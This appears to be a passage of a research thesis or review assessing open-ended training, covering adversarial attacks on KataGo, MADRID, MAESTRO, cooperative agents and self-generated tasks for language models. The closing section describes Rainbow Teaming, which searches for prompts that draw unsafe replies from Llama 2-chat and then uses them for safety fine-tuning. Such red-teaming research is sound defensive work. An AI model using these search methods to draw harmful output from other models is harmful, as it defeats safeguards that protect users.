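The main objection to these results is that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in what the designers chose to vary. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that all XLand tasks have the same controls and gadgets, objects with similar physical properties, and a limited set of floor tiles. Their generated test games are new combinations of known predicates. Of the kinds of novelty described earlier, XLand tests new instances, combinations and goals, but hardly any new rules.

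Samvelyan could reply that people also learn in a world with constant physics, and nobody says they fail to generalise because gravity never changes. This is a fair point about physics but less convincing about the building blocks, because people regularly meet objects and situations that nobody designed for them to practise with. The agent that fell into the chasm knew how to make a ramp in at least one other task, but one unfamiliar feature of the landscape was enough to make it fail.

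SIMA 2 is partial evidence against the objection that agents generalise poorly to unseen games. It completed some tasks in ASKA and Minecraft without practice, although both games have their own menus, objects and rules. In The Gunk, a story-based game with a suction tool unlike anything in its training, it worked out how to use the tool from the on-screen prompts. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game, although a person told it what to do at each stage.

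These successes depend on a different kind of broad common ground. Commercial games share conventions for keyboards, menus and on-screen hints, and Gemini had learned from a vast amount of text and images before it played any game. The XLand agent had neither advantage, and it couldn't attempt ASKA because its controls and goal language exist only in XLand.

The experiments with self-generated practice tested SIMA 2 in settings closer to those it had practised in. Its performance improved in ASKA after practice in the same game, and in Genie 3's countryside after practice in Genie 3's cities. A stronger test would train one copy of the agent in generated worlds and another for just as long on the original ten environments, then compare them in a commercial game that neither had played.

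## Unseen opponents and partners

Samvelyan's fifth claim is that open-ended training also produces agents that can cope with co-players they have never met. Success on new mazes is weak evidence for this, because mazes don't react to the agent. Even the XLand agent, which trained with a growing pool of co-players, couldn't lead an unfamiliar co-player onto a particular floor.

### Partners with private conventions

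An opponent can notice and exploit an agent's habits. A partner may be trying to adjust to the agent while the agent adjusts to it. Partners that practise together can also settle on a private convention, a way of coordinating that works only because both learned it.

Suppose two agents meet head-on in a corridor, and each must step to its own left or right. If both step left or both step right, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0. One training run produces agents that always go left, and another produces agents that always go right.

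| | Partner from run A (left) | Partner from run B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from run A (left) | 1 | 0 |
| Agent from run B (right) | 0 | 1 |

In self-play, where an agent plays with copies of itself, both agents score 1. In cross-play, where it plays with separately trained agents, they score 0. Testing each agent in a thousand new corridors would not reveal this failure if it were always paired with its usual partner. More self-play would not fix it, because an agent that switched to the other side of the corridor while its partner did not would drop from 1 to 0.

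An agent with memory could copy the side its partner chose last time. With a partner that always goes right, it would collide at most once. But if two copying agents start on different sides, each copies the other, and they swap sides and collide every time they meet. A good rule for a fixed partner can therefore fail with a partner that is adapting too. (If each tossed a coin after a collision, they would have an even chance of passing at the next attempt.)

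### Exploitability

Go, chess and many other contests are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, an agent may beat nearly everyone and still have a weakness that the right opponent could use every time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe this weakness in terms of exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains over the result of perfect play by both sides:

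exploitability(π) = max over opponents σ of U(σ, π) − v

Here U(σ, π) is the opponent's average score against the agent, and v is what the opponent would get if both played perfectly. Like the largest regret over a set of mazes, this measures the worst case.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so the agent's exploitability is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The same agent averages 0 against an opponent that chooses uniformly at random, so testing it only against that opponent would not reveal the weakness.

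Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for anyone to work out the best opponent against a particular agent. Researchers can instead train an opponent to beat that agent and count the opponent's wins. This gives only a lower limit on the agent's exploitability, because a better opponent may exist.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo uses it to search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

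The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's internal values. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers started training against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones with more search.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

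They repeated the training against the protected program and got an adversary with a different strategy. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. The table gives this adversary's results against KataGo without the extra rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
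| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses its ring of stones.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary, since even amateurs do. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

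People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

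The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The expert understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it. Claim 5 requires a trained agent to generalise in this way.

KataGo's failure challenges the expectation that self-play produces robust agents. Self-play gives an agent an endless supply of opponents at its own level, and idealised versions of it provably lead to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit in a zero-sum game. KataGo's training made it far stronger than any person but did not reach such an equilibrium.

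### Three attempts to repair it

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three fixes in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developers had already begun the simplest one in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In one test against a network from May 2023, it lost all 50 games, although KataGo used only 32 visits per move.

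For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo until it could resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With 256 visits, each new version won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against. KataGo also kept its defences against the adversaries from earlier rounds.

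New adversaries beat both repaired programs.

| Repaired KataGo | New attack | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 visits | 47% |
| December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 visits | 42% |
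| After nine rounds | Long, thin ring | 512 visits | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The other attacks are all variants of the ring. People barely notice the differences between these variants and find them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each one separately.

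The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a different type. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble recognising a ring that spans much of it. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat that program too.

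They now suspect self-play itself. An agent that only plays an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may never encounter positions that would expose its mistake. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it mainly by ruling out the network type, not by training an equally strong program without self-play.

### Finding a football team's weaknesses

Training a new adversary takes a lot of computing power and may uncover only one weakness. Samvelyan's MADRID looks for many weaknesses without training anything. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example found in each of many categories instead of only the best one overall.

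His target was TiZero, a program that plays simulated football with eleven players on each side. TiZero controls ten of its team's players, and the game controls the goalkeeper. TiZero trained for 45 days, partly by self-play, and its developers claimed that it had mastered the game.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts. It compares TiZero with 51 reference policies, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. Its search repeats four steps and stores, for each cell and reference policy, the starting position where TiZero does worst compared with that policy.

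1. Pick a stored starting position and its reference policy.
2. Move the players and the ball slightly, at random.
3. Let the reference policy play TiZero from there, then let TiZero play itself from the same position.
4. Store the new position if TiZero's estimated regret is higher than for the position already in that cell.

The estimated regret is the reference policy's average result minus TiZero's, where a game counts as 1 if the policy scores, 0 if there is no goal and −1 if it concedes. Each average is taken over four short games. Suppose the reference policy scores in three games and the fourth is goalless, so it averages 0.75. TiZero starts from the same side, concedes in one game and plays three goalless ones, so it averages −0.25. The estimated regret is then 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1.

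On random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. On the positions MADRID found, the reference policies scored against it about 70% of the time. In one such position, a TiZero player shoots into his own goal, while the reference policies often counterattack and score. In another, an opponent jogs past three TiZero defenders and scores. TiZero's players always sprint, and they defend mainly by getting in the way instead of tackling, which leaves them vulnerable to slow-moving opponents.

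The slow runner is better evidence about unseen opponents than the own goal, which may have more to do with an unusual arrangement of players than with the opponent. In self-play, TiZero usually faced another team of sprinters, so it had little reason to learn to tackle a jogging player.

The 70% doesn't measure how often TiZero would fail in ordinary matches, because MADRID scatters the players over the pitch, sometimes in ways that a real match might never produce. MADRID also keeps the highest of many regret estimates, each based on only a few games, so luck may have inflated some of those it keeps. Samvelyan did not retrain TiZero on the weaknesses MADRID found, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would have helped TiZero more than it helped KataGo.

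### Choosing the arena and the opponent together

To improve generalisation to unseen opponents, Samvelyan and his colleagues proposed *MAESTRO* (2023), which extends regret-based level selection to two-player games by choosing the environment and the opponent as a pair. The hardest opponent in an empty arena may be one that attacks head-on, while the hardest in an arena full of winding corridors may be one that hides.

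Samvelyan illustrates the point with invented regrets for a learning agent in four environments against three opponents.

| Opponent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A method that chooses the environment and the opponent separately picks environment 3 and opponent C, which have the highest average regret. Together they give a regret of 0.4. The agent's worst combination is opponent A in environment 1, with a regret of 0.6, but the method misses it because neither has the highest average.

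MAESTRO finds such combinations by keeping a separate list of high-regret environments for each opponent. The opponents are frozen copies of the learning agent from earlier in training, so changes in the opponent can't make the regret estimates out of date.

1. Choose an opponent, usually the one whose list contains the environment with the highest regret.
2. Apply robust level replay to that opponent's list, with equal chances of replaying an environment and trying a new one. As before, the agent learns only from replays.
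3. From time to time, add a frozen copy of the agent to the opponents, with an empty list.

Every opponent keeps at least a small chance of being selected, so that the agent doesn't forget how to beat the easier ones. With ten opponents and the setting used in the experiments, the agent plays 91% of its games against the hardest opponent and 1% against each of the others.

### MAESTRO's results

The researchers compared MAESTRO with six combinations of existing methods for choosing environments and opponents. Environments were chosen either at random or by robust level replay. The opponent was the agent's current self, a past version chosen uniformly at random, or a past version chosen by how often it beat the agent.

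In LaserTag, two agents hunt each other through a grid of walls, and each sees only the 5 by 5 area in front of it. The researchers trained ten agents with each method on random grids, then matched them against agents from the other methods on 13 grids designed by people. MAESTRO's agents had the highest average score. One variant of MAESTRO chose opponents at random and another chose them by win rate. Both did worse, which suggests that choosing opponents by regret helped.

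The other game was a top-down car race where cars can block and push each other. The researchers trained five agents with each method on random tracks and raced them on 21 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. MAESTRO's agents again did best and spent less time off the track.

MAESTRO's agents also beat specialists that had trained for just as long on a single grid or track, even though MAESTRO's agents had never seen that layout. The comparison covered four grids and three tracks. The result suggests that the specialists had overfitted to the opponents they practised against. But MAESTRO's agents had trained with more varied opponents and layouts, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

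These results support claim 5 for ordinary unfamiliar opponents. The test opponents were trained with rival methods, and none had trained specifically to beat MAESTRO's agents. KataGo would also pass this kind of test, since it beats almost every opponent that isn't looking for its weaknesses.

Samvelyan also offers a theoretical guarantee that if training reaches equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game where both players see everything, the agent plays a Nash equilibrium strategy in every environment that the training still uses. Idealised self-play has a similar guarantee in Go, which is a game of this kind, but KataGo shows how far practical training can fall short of such an equilibrium. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know when MAESTRO would reach one.

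### Training with varied partners

MAESTRO is designed for games against opponents. In a cooperative game, a better opponent strategy doesn't help. To cooperate with a new partner, the agent may have to give up a convention that works perfectly with its usual one.

In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues proposed a simple method called Fictitious Co-Play. They train several agents separately by self-play and save copies of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. They then train a new agent with all the copies as partners. In the corridor, its partners might include some that always go left, some that always go right and some beginners that wander. The new agent can't do well by always choosing one side, so it has to watch what its partner does.

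They tested the method in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen to prepare and deliver soup. With human partners, the new agents scored higher than both agents trained by self-play and agents trained with a model of human play. Participants also preferred working with the new agents. The half-trained copies were important, perhaps because people also hesitate and make mistakes in an unfamiliar kitchen.

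The method works only if the separate training runs produce different conventions. If every run produces agents that go left, the new agent learns nothing about partners that go right. The method also needs a population of partners, usually for one kitchen at a time. An agent trained this way may fail in a slightly different kitchen.

### One partner in many environments

Kunal Jha and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025 with Cross-Environment Cooperation. They trained agents with a single partner but in a huge variety of environments, using programs that can generate billions of solvable coordination problems. When paired with people, these agents performed better than agents trained with competing methods, and people had a higher opinion of them.

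This is surprising because an agent that practises with only one partner seems likely to develop private conventions. A variation on the corridor example suggests why it might not. If boxes sometimes block the left side and sometimes the right, "always go left" fails even in self-play. The agents have to look at the boxes and at each other, and those habits also help with a stranger. Jha and colleagues similarly suggest that practising in many situations teaches agents general norms of cooperation.

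Varied environments can't remove every private convention. In a corridor with no boxes, left and right are equally good, so two separately trained agents could still choose different sides. The method should therefore help most where the layout makes one way of coordinating better than the others, as kitchen layouts often do.

Cross-Environment Cooperation is still the most direct support for claim 5, because training on varied tasks prepared agents for new partners as well as new layouts. Fictitious Co-Play prepares agents for new partners by varying the partners they train with. Combining the two methods might work better than either alone, particularly for conventions that changing the layout can't rule out.

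### Choosing battles from video

In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) used a small video-language model to decide what teams in StarCraft II should practise next. After each stage of training, the model receives a recording of one battle, the team's win rate and a list of past tasks, and recommends the next battle.

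Video can show progress that the score doesn't measure. In one battle, the team reduced the enemy to a single unit and then lost. Its win rate was 0%, so a method based only on results might have rated the battle too hard. The video model recommended more practice on it, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

Pantè and colleagues then gave each team extra training on three battles that had not appeared in any curriculum.

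| Method for choosing practice battles | 10 marines against 11 | 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| Same model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Random choice | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Level replay, better version | 4% | 0% | 3% |

The video made almost no difference in the first battle, helped greatly in the second, and helped somewhat in the third. Level replay did much worse than random choice, another sign that common regret estimates can select poor tasks.

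However, the study is weak evidence for claim 5. The enemy was always the game's built-in program, and the members of each team had trained together, so no agent had to work with an unfamiliar partner. The teams also practised for 10 million steps on each test battle before being scored, so the scores show that a well-chosen set of earlier battles can help a team learn a new one faster.

### Language-model agents among strangers

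Unlike the corridor agents, language models have learned many human conventions from text and can ask a partner what it intends to do. Two language-model agents in a corridor could agree to keep left. But when the other side has interests of its own, it may bluff or break a promise, so the agent has to judge whether to believe it.

The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested entrants' agents in unfamiliar social situations with a variety of other agents. It used Concordia, a simulation in which characters act and talk in ordinary language. Some situations required bargaining, and others required agents to contribute to a common goal although each could gain by leaving the work to the rest.

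Chandler Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The situations were mixed-motive, so an agent could fail either by being too selfish or by letting others take advantage of it.

These agents used language models from 2024, and the best models of 2026 might do much better, as they do on new games. But in social situations, unlike in those games, an agent's success depends partly on who else is present. A stronger model may also face stronger opponents, so being more capable in general won't necessarily make it harder to exploit.

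### Whether more generated opponents would be enough

The Go repairs are the most serious evidence against claim 5. The nine-round repair is close to what Samvelyan recommends, since it keeps generating opponents that target the agent's current weaknesses. KataGo learned to beat each of these opponents, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the repaired program, then won 81% of its games against it.

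Samvelyan could object that these opponents were not varied enough. Each adversary was made by training the previous one further, and all of them used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues list a lack of diversity in training as one of the main gaps. A search like MADRID, which keeps many different weaknesses, might have produced a better set of opponents.

Nine rounds may also have been too few. Wang and colleagues noted that breaking the first repair took more computing power for each gain in win rate than the original attack had, and thought that much more training of this kind might make KataGo take too much computing power to exploit. The later results give some support to this. When the program trained over nine rounds used a lot of search, it was harder to beat than the original, and the adversary with the long, thin ring became less effective.

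But lack of variety can't fully explain why KataGo kept losing to rings. It had practised against many of them, and an amateur can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo evidently learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general principle. Training against more opponents will help only if the agent can generalise from them, and that ability is what the training was supposed to produce.

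The attack is also a demanding test, because the adversary could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as it liked, while KataGo could not learn from its defeats. A human champion might have exploitable habits too if someone could replay the same game against them a million times. This makes the failure easier to excuse, but it is still dangerous because anyone can download KataGo and practise against it in the same way. The expert who beat KataGo on a public server needed only the adversary's game records.

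Claim 5 therefore holds better for some co-players than for others. Varied training has helped agents work with human strangers in a kitchen and beat unfamiliar opponents in small games, but it has not produced a Go program that can withstand an opponent trained to beat it, at least in the versions tested up to May 2024. Good results with typical strangers may be enough for a household robot, because most people it meets want it to succeed, but probably not for a spam filter, because spammers will keep changing their messages until one gets through.

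## Open-ended training of language-model agents

So far, the evidence for Claim 4 comes from agents trained on tasks built from parts that designers chose in advance, such as walls and floors or XLand's predicates. Language models may avoid this limit, because a model that can write a program can also write a task with its own rules and test of success. A typical training loop has five steps.

1. A model or program writes a task and a way to check the answer automatically.
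2. Software discards tasks that don't work, such as a program that crashes.
3. The learner attempts each task several times, and the software drops tasks that it always or never solves.
4. RL adjusts the learner towards the attempts that passed the check.
5. The generator writes new tasks that suit what the learner can now do.

Without step 5, the process only produces a batch of synthetic tasks. It isn't open-ended, because an open-ended loop has to respond to the learner. A developer might generate 100,000 problems and train on them for a month. If the learner masters them in a week, the other three weeks are wasted, as they would be if people had written the problems. The batch may be large and varied, but it is still the kind of fixed, finite set that leads to poor generalisation according to claim 3.

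### Large sets of generated environments

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, on more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, some of them taken from real software projects. For the fully synthetic part, an agent filled a database (with hotels and train times, say), wrote tools for searching it, and then wrote a task with a solution and a program to check answers. The agent made the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

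RL on these synthetic tasks alone improved the model's scores on several tests of tool use in environments it had not trained in, while RL on only programming and web search did not. This is good evidence that training on varied generated tasks helps models use new tools, and it comes from a larger model than most academic studies use. But DeepSeek generated the tasks before training on them, so the result supports training on varied tasks, not on an endless supply of new ones.

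RLVE, which Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues introduced in November 2025, is a partial step towards a loop. People wrote its 400 environments, but each can generate unlimited problems and adjust their difficulty to the model. A sorting environment, for example, can supply longer lists once the model reliably sorts short ones. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already undergone extensive RL. Training it in the 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing its original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power.

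This looks like a plateau in learning, and new environments got the model past it. The difficulty adapts to the learner, but the set of 400 environments is fixed, so a model that has learned to sort lists of any length gains nothing from longer lists.

### A model that sets its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let the learner write the tasks as well as solve them. Each task comes from a short program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so that 4 gives 9. The model can practise on it in three ways:

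- predicting the output, given the program and the input 4
- finding an input that produces 9, given the program
- writing the program, given a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, with further pairs held back for the check

A Python interpreter runs each proposed program twice to check that the result is the same, and it rejects programs that use certain risky packages. When the model proposes a new task, it is given some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

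The same model earns reward in both roles. As solver, it gets 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it gets a reward that depends on the solver's success rate *r*:

proposer's reward = 1 − *r*, or 0 if *r* is 0 or 1

For a solver that makes eight attempts, the table compares this with *p*(1 − *p*), the learnability measure that Rutherford and colleagues used for mazes.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Proposer's reward | Learnability |
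|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula rewards the proposer most for tasks that the solver nearly always fails, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The proposer would get almost the maximum reward for a task that the solver got right once by luck.

The researchers trained several small models this way and tested them on programming and mathematics problems written by people. In their main result, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained by RL on human-selected problems. However, the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5, one general and one specialised in code. The results are more mixed when the models compared have the same starting point.

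| Starting model | RL training | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| General | Own tasks (Absolute Zero) | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| General | 57,000 selected mathematics problems | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Code | None | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Code | Own tasks (Absolute Zero) | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| Code | 22,000 selected programming problems | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |

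Human-selected problems gave the better result when training started from the general model, while self-generated tasks did better when it started from the code model. The improvement in mathematics is the most relevant result for claim 4, since the model had practised only on programs. Still, the general model ended at about the level of Qwen's ordinary instruction-following version, which averaged 46.7%. Small differences also mean little here, because two of the six mathematics tests have 30 problems each, and one more correct answer on either adds about 0.3 points to the overall average.

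When the researchers stopped training the proposer to choose tasks by difficulty and simply asked the current model for tasks, the general model's average fell from 46.8% to 45.4%, so it kept 5.6 of its 7.0 points of improvement. Removing one of the three kinds of exercise, or hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer, lowered the average by about 3 points. Variety seems to have mattered more than difficulty, at least over this length of training.

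An endless supply of tasks didn't always keep the learner improving either. On tasks similar to those in training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 training steps, but a 3-billion-parameter model levelled off even as it trained on more tasks it had generated itself.

### Self-play on three small games

In self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, so nobody has to write harder tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play against themselves at noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple trading game. The models reasoned in words before each move and received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

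Training one model to play both sides was unstable at first. After about 200 steps, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only its moves. Comparing each result with the average for that game and side fixed this. Suppose the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4. A win then counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the first player and 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4 for the second, for whom winning is harder.

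They then tested the models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involve games.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base, average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model | 39.7% |
| Self-play on poker only | 43.4% |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5% |

Surprisingly, training on poker improved the model's mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that the model learned habits such as working through cases one by one, which appeared in 72% of its late game records and 71% of its mathematics solutions. Poker alone accounted for 9.4 points of the 10.5-point gain, and two more games added only 1.1.

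The improvement was also much smaller in models that had already been post-trained. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points and a DeepSeek reasoning model gained 1.4. Self-play may therefore have taught the base models mostly what ordinary post-training would have.

Results on unseen games support the same conclusion. The opponent was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the averages are calculated from the published win rates.

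| Model | Three training games | Three unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 18% | 19% |
| Ordinary instruction-following version | 49% | 66% |
| Self-play on three games | 47% | 72% |

The self-play model was slightly worse than the ordinary version at the games it had trained on and somewhat better at new games. In a dice game, the raw model won 0.2% of the time and every trained model won more than 97%. A gap that large suggests that the raw model was failing to make legal moves, rather than that the trained models had transferred skills from poker.

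Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised the model's win rate against it from 0% to 62.5% but improved reasoning less than self-play did. This is direct evidence that an adapting opponent helps. Liu and colleagues also note that the self-play model won about half its games against its recent self throughout training, which they take as a sign that the games stayed challenging. The reasoning scores are better evidence, because a model that had stopped learning would also win half its games against itself. Self-play on only three simple games can't provide novelty for long, since two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses.

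### Environments and policies written as code

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the agents as Python programs. Each round, the model writes several policies for the latest environment, and the software keeps the best. The model then writes several altered environments, and the software keeps the one where existing policies do worst. The environments began as empty rooms and developed into mazes with several locked doors, whose keys the agent had to collect in the right order.

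A policy written for the newest maze may fail in an older one. COvolve therefore keeps every policy and picks one at random before each run, with probabilities chosen to make the worst result as good as possible. Suppose there are two policies and two environments, with these success rates.

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 40% |
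| A in a third of runs, B in the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The researchers tested the result on three standard mazes and in an unfamiliar town in a driving simulator.

| Method | Three standard mazes | Unfamiliar town |
|---|---|---|
| Latest policy only | 100% in each | 62% |
| Any earlier policy, with equal chances | 62% to 86% | 13% |
| COvolve | 100% in each | 71% |

The maze results don't show a clear difference between COvolve and simply using the latest policy. These mazes had at most one locked door and were much easier than the ones COvolve had generated. COvolve led by 9 points in the driving test, but that result comes from only two runs of the whole process. The clearest evidence for gradual generation is that GPT-5.2 consistently failed when the researchers asked it for a policy for the hardest environment without the intermediate steps.

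COvolve does not change GPT-5.2 itself, so it tests whether a loop can produce better programs, not whether the loop makes a language model generalise better. The loop did not include the standard mazes, but GPT-5.2's training data probably did, because the mazes belong to a public test suite that predates the model.

Because the loop searches for the lowest success rate rather than the highest regret, it would favour impossible environments, as the score-minimising adversaries did in the experiments of Dennis and colleagues. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this by making GPT-5.2 build each environment from prepared functions that guarantee a solution, so a person still sets the boundaries of each world, as in earlier methods.

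Researchers have since extended the idea to other parts of training. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, an August 2026 survey, cites methods that improve agents together with their simulators, world models and evaluators.

### How much a fixed set can achieve

The case for an open-ended training loop depends partly on how well language-model agents generalise without one. In *GROW*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by RL on eight Minecraft tasks and tested it on more than 800. The new tasks had the same controls and rules as the training tasks but different targets, such as a different block to mine or item to make.

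Dividing the improvement on unseen tasks by the improvement on trained tasks gives the share that carried over.

| Kind of task | Trained tasks | Unseen tasks | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and mining blocks | 35.0% → 90.0% | 41.9% → 59.2% | 17.3 / 55.0 = 0.31 |
| Making items through menus | 10.0% → 92.5% | 21.3% → 68.2% | 46.9 / 82.5 = 0.57 |
| Combat | 45.0% → 85.0% | 19.8% → 47.5% | 27.7 / 40.0 = 0.69 |

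Menu tasks may carry over well because making a furnace and making a cake use the same recipe book. Mining depends more on recognising a particular block in a particular landscape.

The figure for combat is high partly because the trained combat tasks started at 45% and had less room to improve. RL removed 60% of failures on unseen menu tasks, but only 35% on unseen combat tasks and 30% on unseen mining tasks. All these figures are rough, because each kind has only two to four trained tasks and success varied widely from task to task. The unseen tasks were new to the RL stage, but the model had first imitated a large collection of human play, which may have included some of them.

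As in the tool-use study by Lv and colleagues, scores rose on both old and new tasks, but the generalisation gap grew, going from −11 to 24 points on menu tasks. The training method also mattered. With the same eight tasks and number of training steps, the standard method, PPO, reached 43.9% on menu tasks overall, compared with 68.4% for GROW.

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied the harness instead of the goal. They generated a few hundred everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating a helpdesk ticket. Software agents proposed each task, built its environment and checking program, tried it out and repaired any faults. They did this once before training, rather than repeatedly during it.

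One copy of a 30-billion-parameter model was trained in a single harness, ZeroClaw, and another copy was trained in three harnesses. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of test tasks solved.

| Tested in | Trained in ZeroClaw only | Trained in all three |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw | 13.5 | 16.0 |
| OpenClaw | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Codex | 4.6 | 20.3 |

OpenClaw and Codex were new interfaces for the copy trained only in ZeroClaw. About a quarter of its improvement carried over to OpenClaw and a third to Codex. The other copy's gains of 9.5 and 20.3 points aren't evidence of better generalisation, because it had trained in those harnesses. They show how much an agent gains when developers know where it will work and train it there. Its extra 2.5 points in ZeroClaw are better evidence that training in varied harnesses helps, because both copies had trained in that harness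 on the same tasks.

These two studies suggest that training on a fixed set of tasks produces skills that partly transfer, and that widening the set helps. Testing claim 4 would require comparing a fixed set with a loop that keeps generating tasks, using the same amount of computing power for both, and neither study does this.

### Generated attacks as safety training

Samvelyan's work with language models applies the idea to safety. He argues in his thesis that safety training needs examples diverse enough to cover many kinds of attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) generates these examples with quality-diversity search, building on MADRID, which had already applied the method to football. It places the prompts in a grid of 100 cells, with ten risk categories along one side and ten styles of request along the other. The search repeats four steps.

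1. Pick a stored prompt and a different cell.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell.
3. Give the new prompt to the model under test, and have a judge model compare the reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell.
4. Keep whichever prompt led to the less safe reply.

Reusing earlier prompts helps because a prompt that works in one category often works in another after small changes. A filter rejects rewrites that stay too close to the original. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike, which would make them less useful for training.

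The researchers ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and fine-tuned the model on 1,200 of the resulting prompts, paired with safe refusals. They then tested it on the other 300 prompts and ran a new search against the fine-tuned model.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to held-back prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
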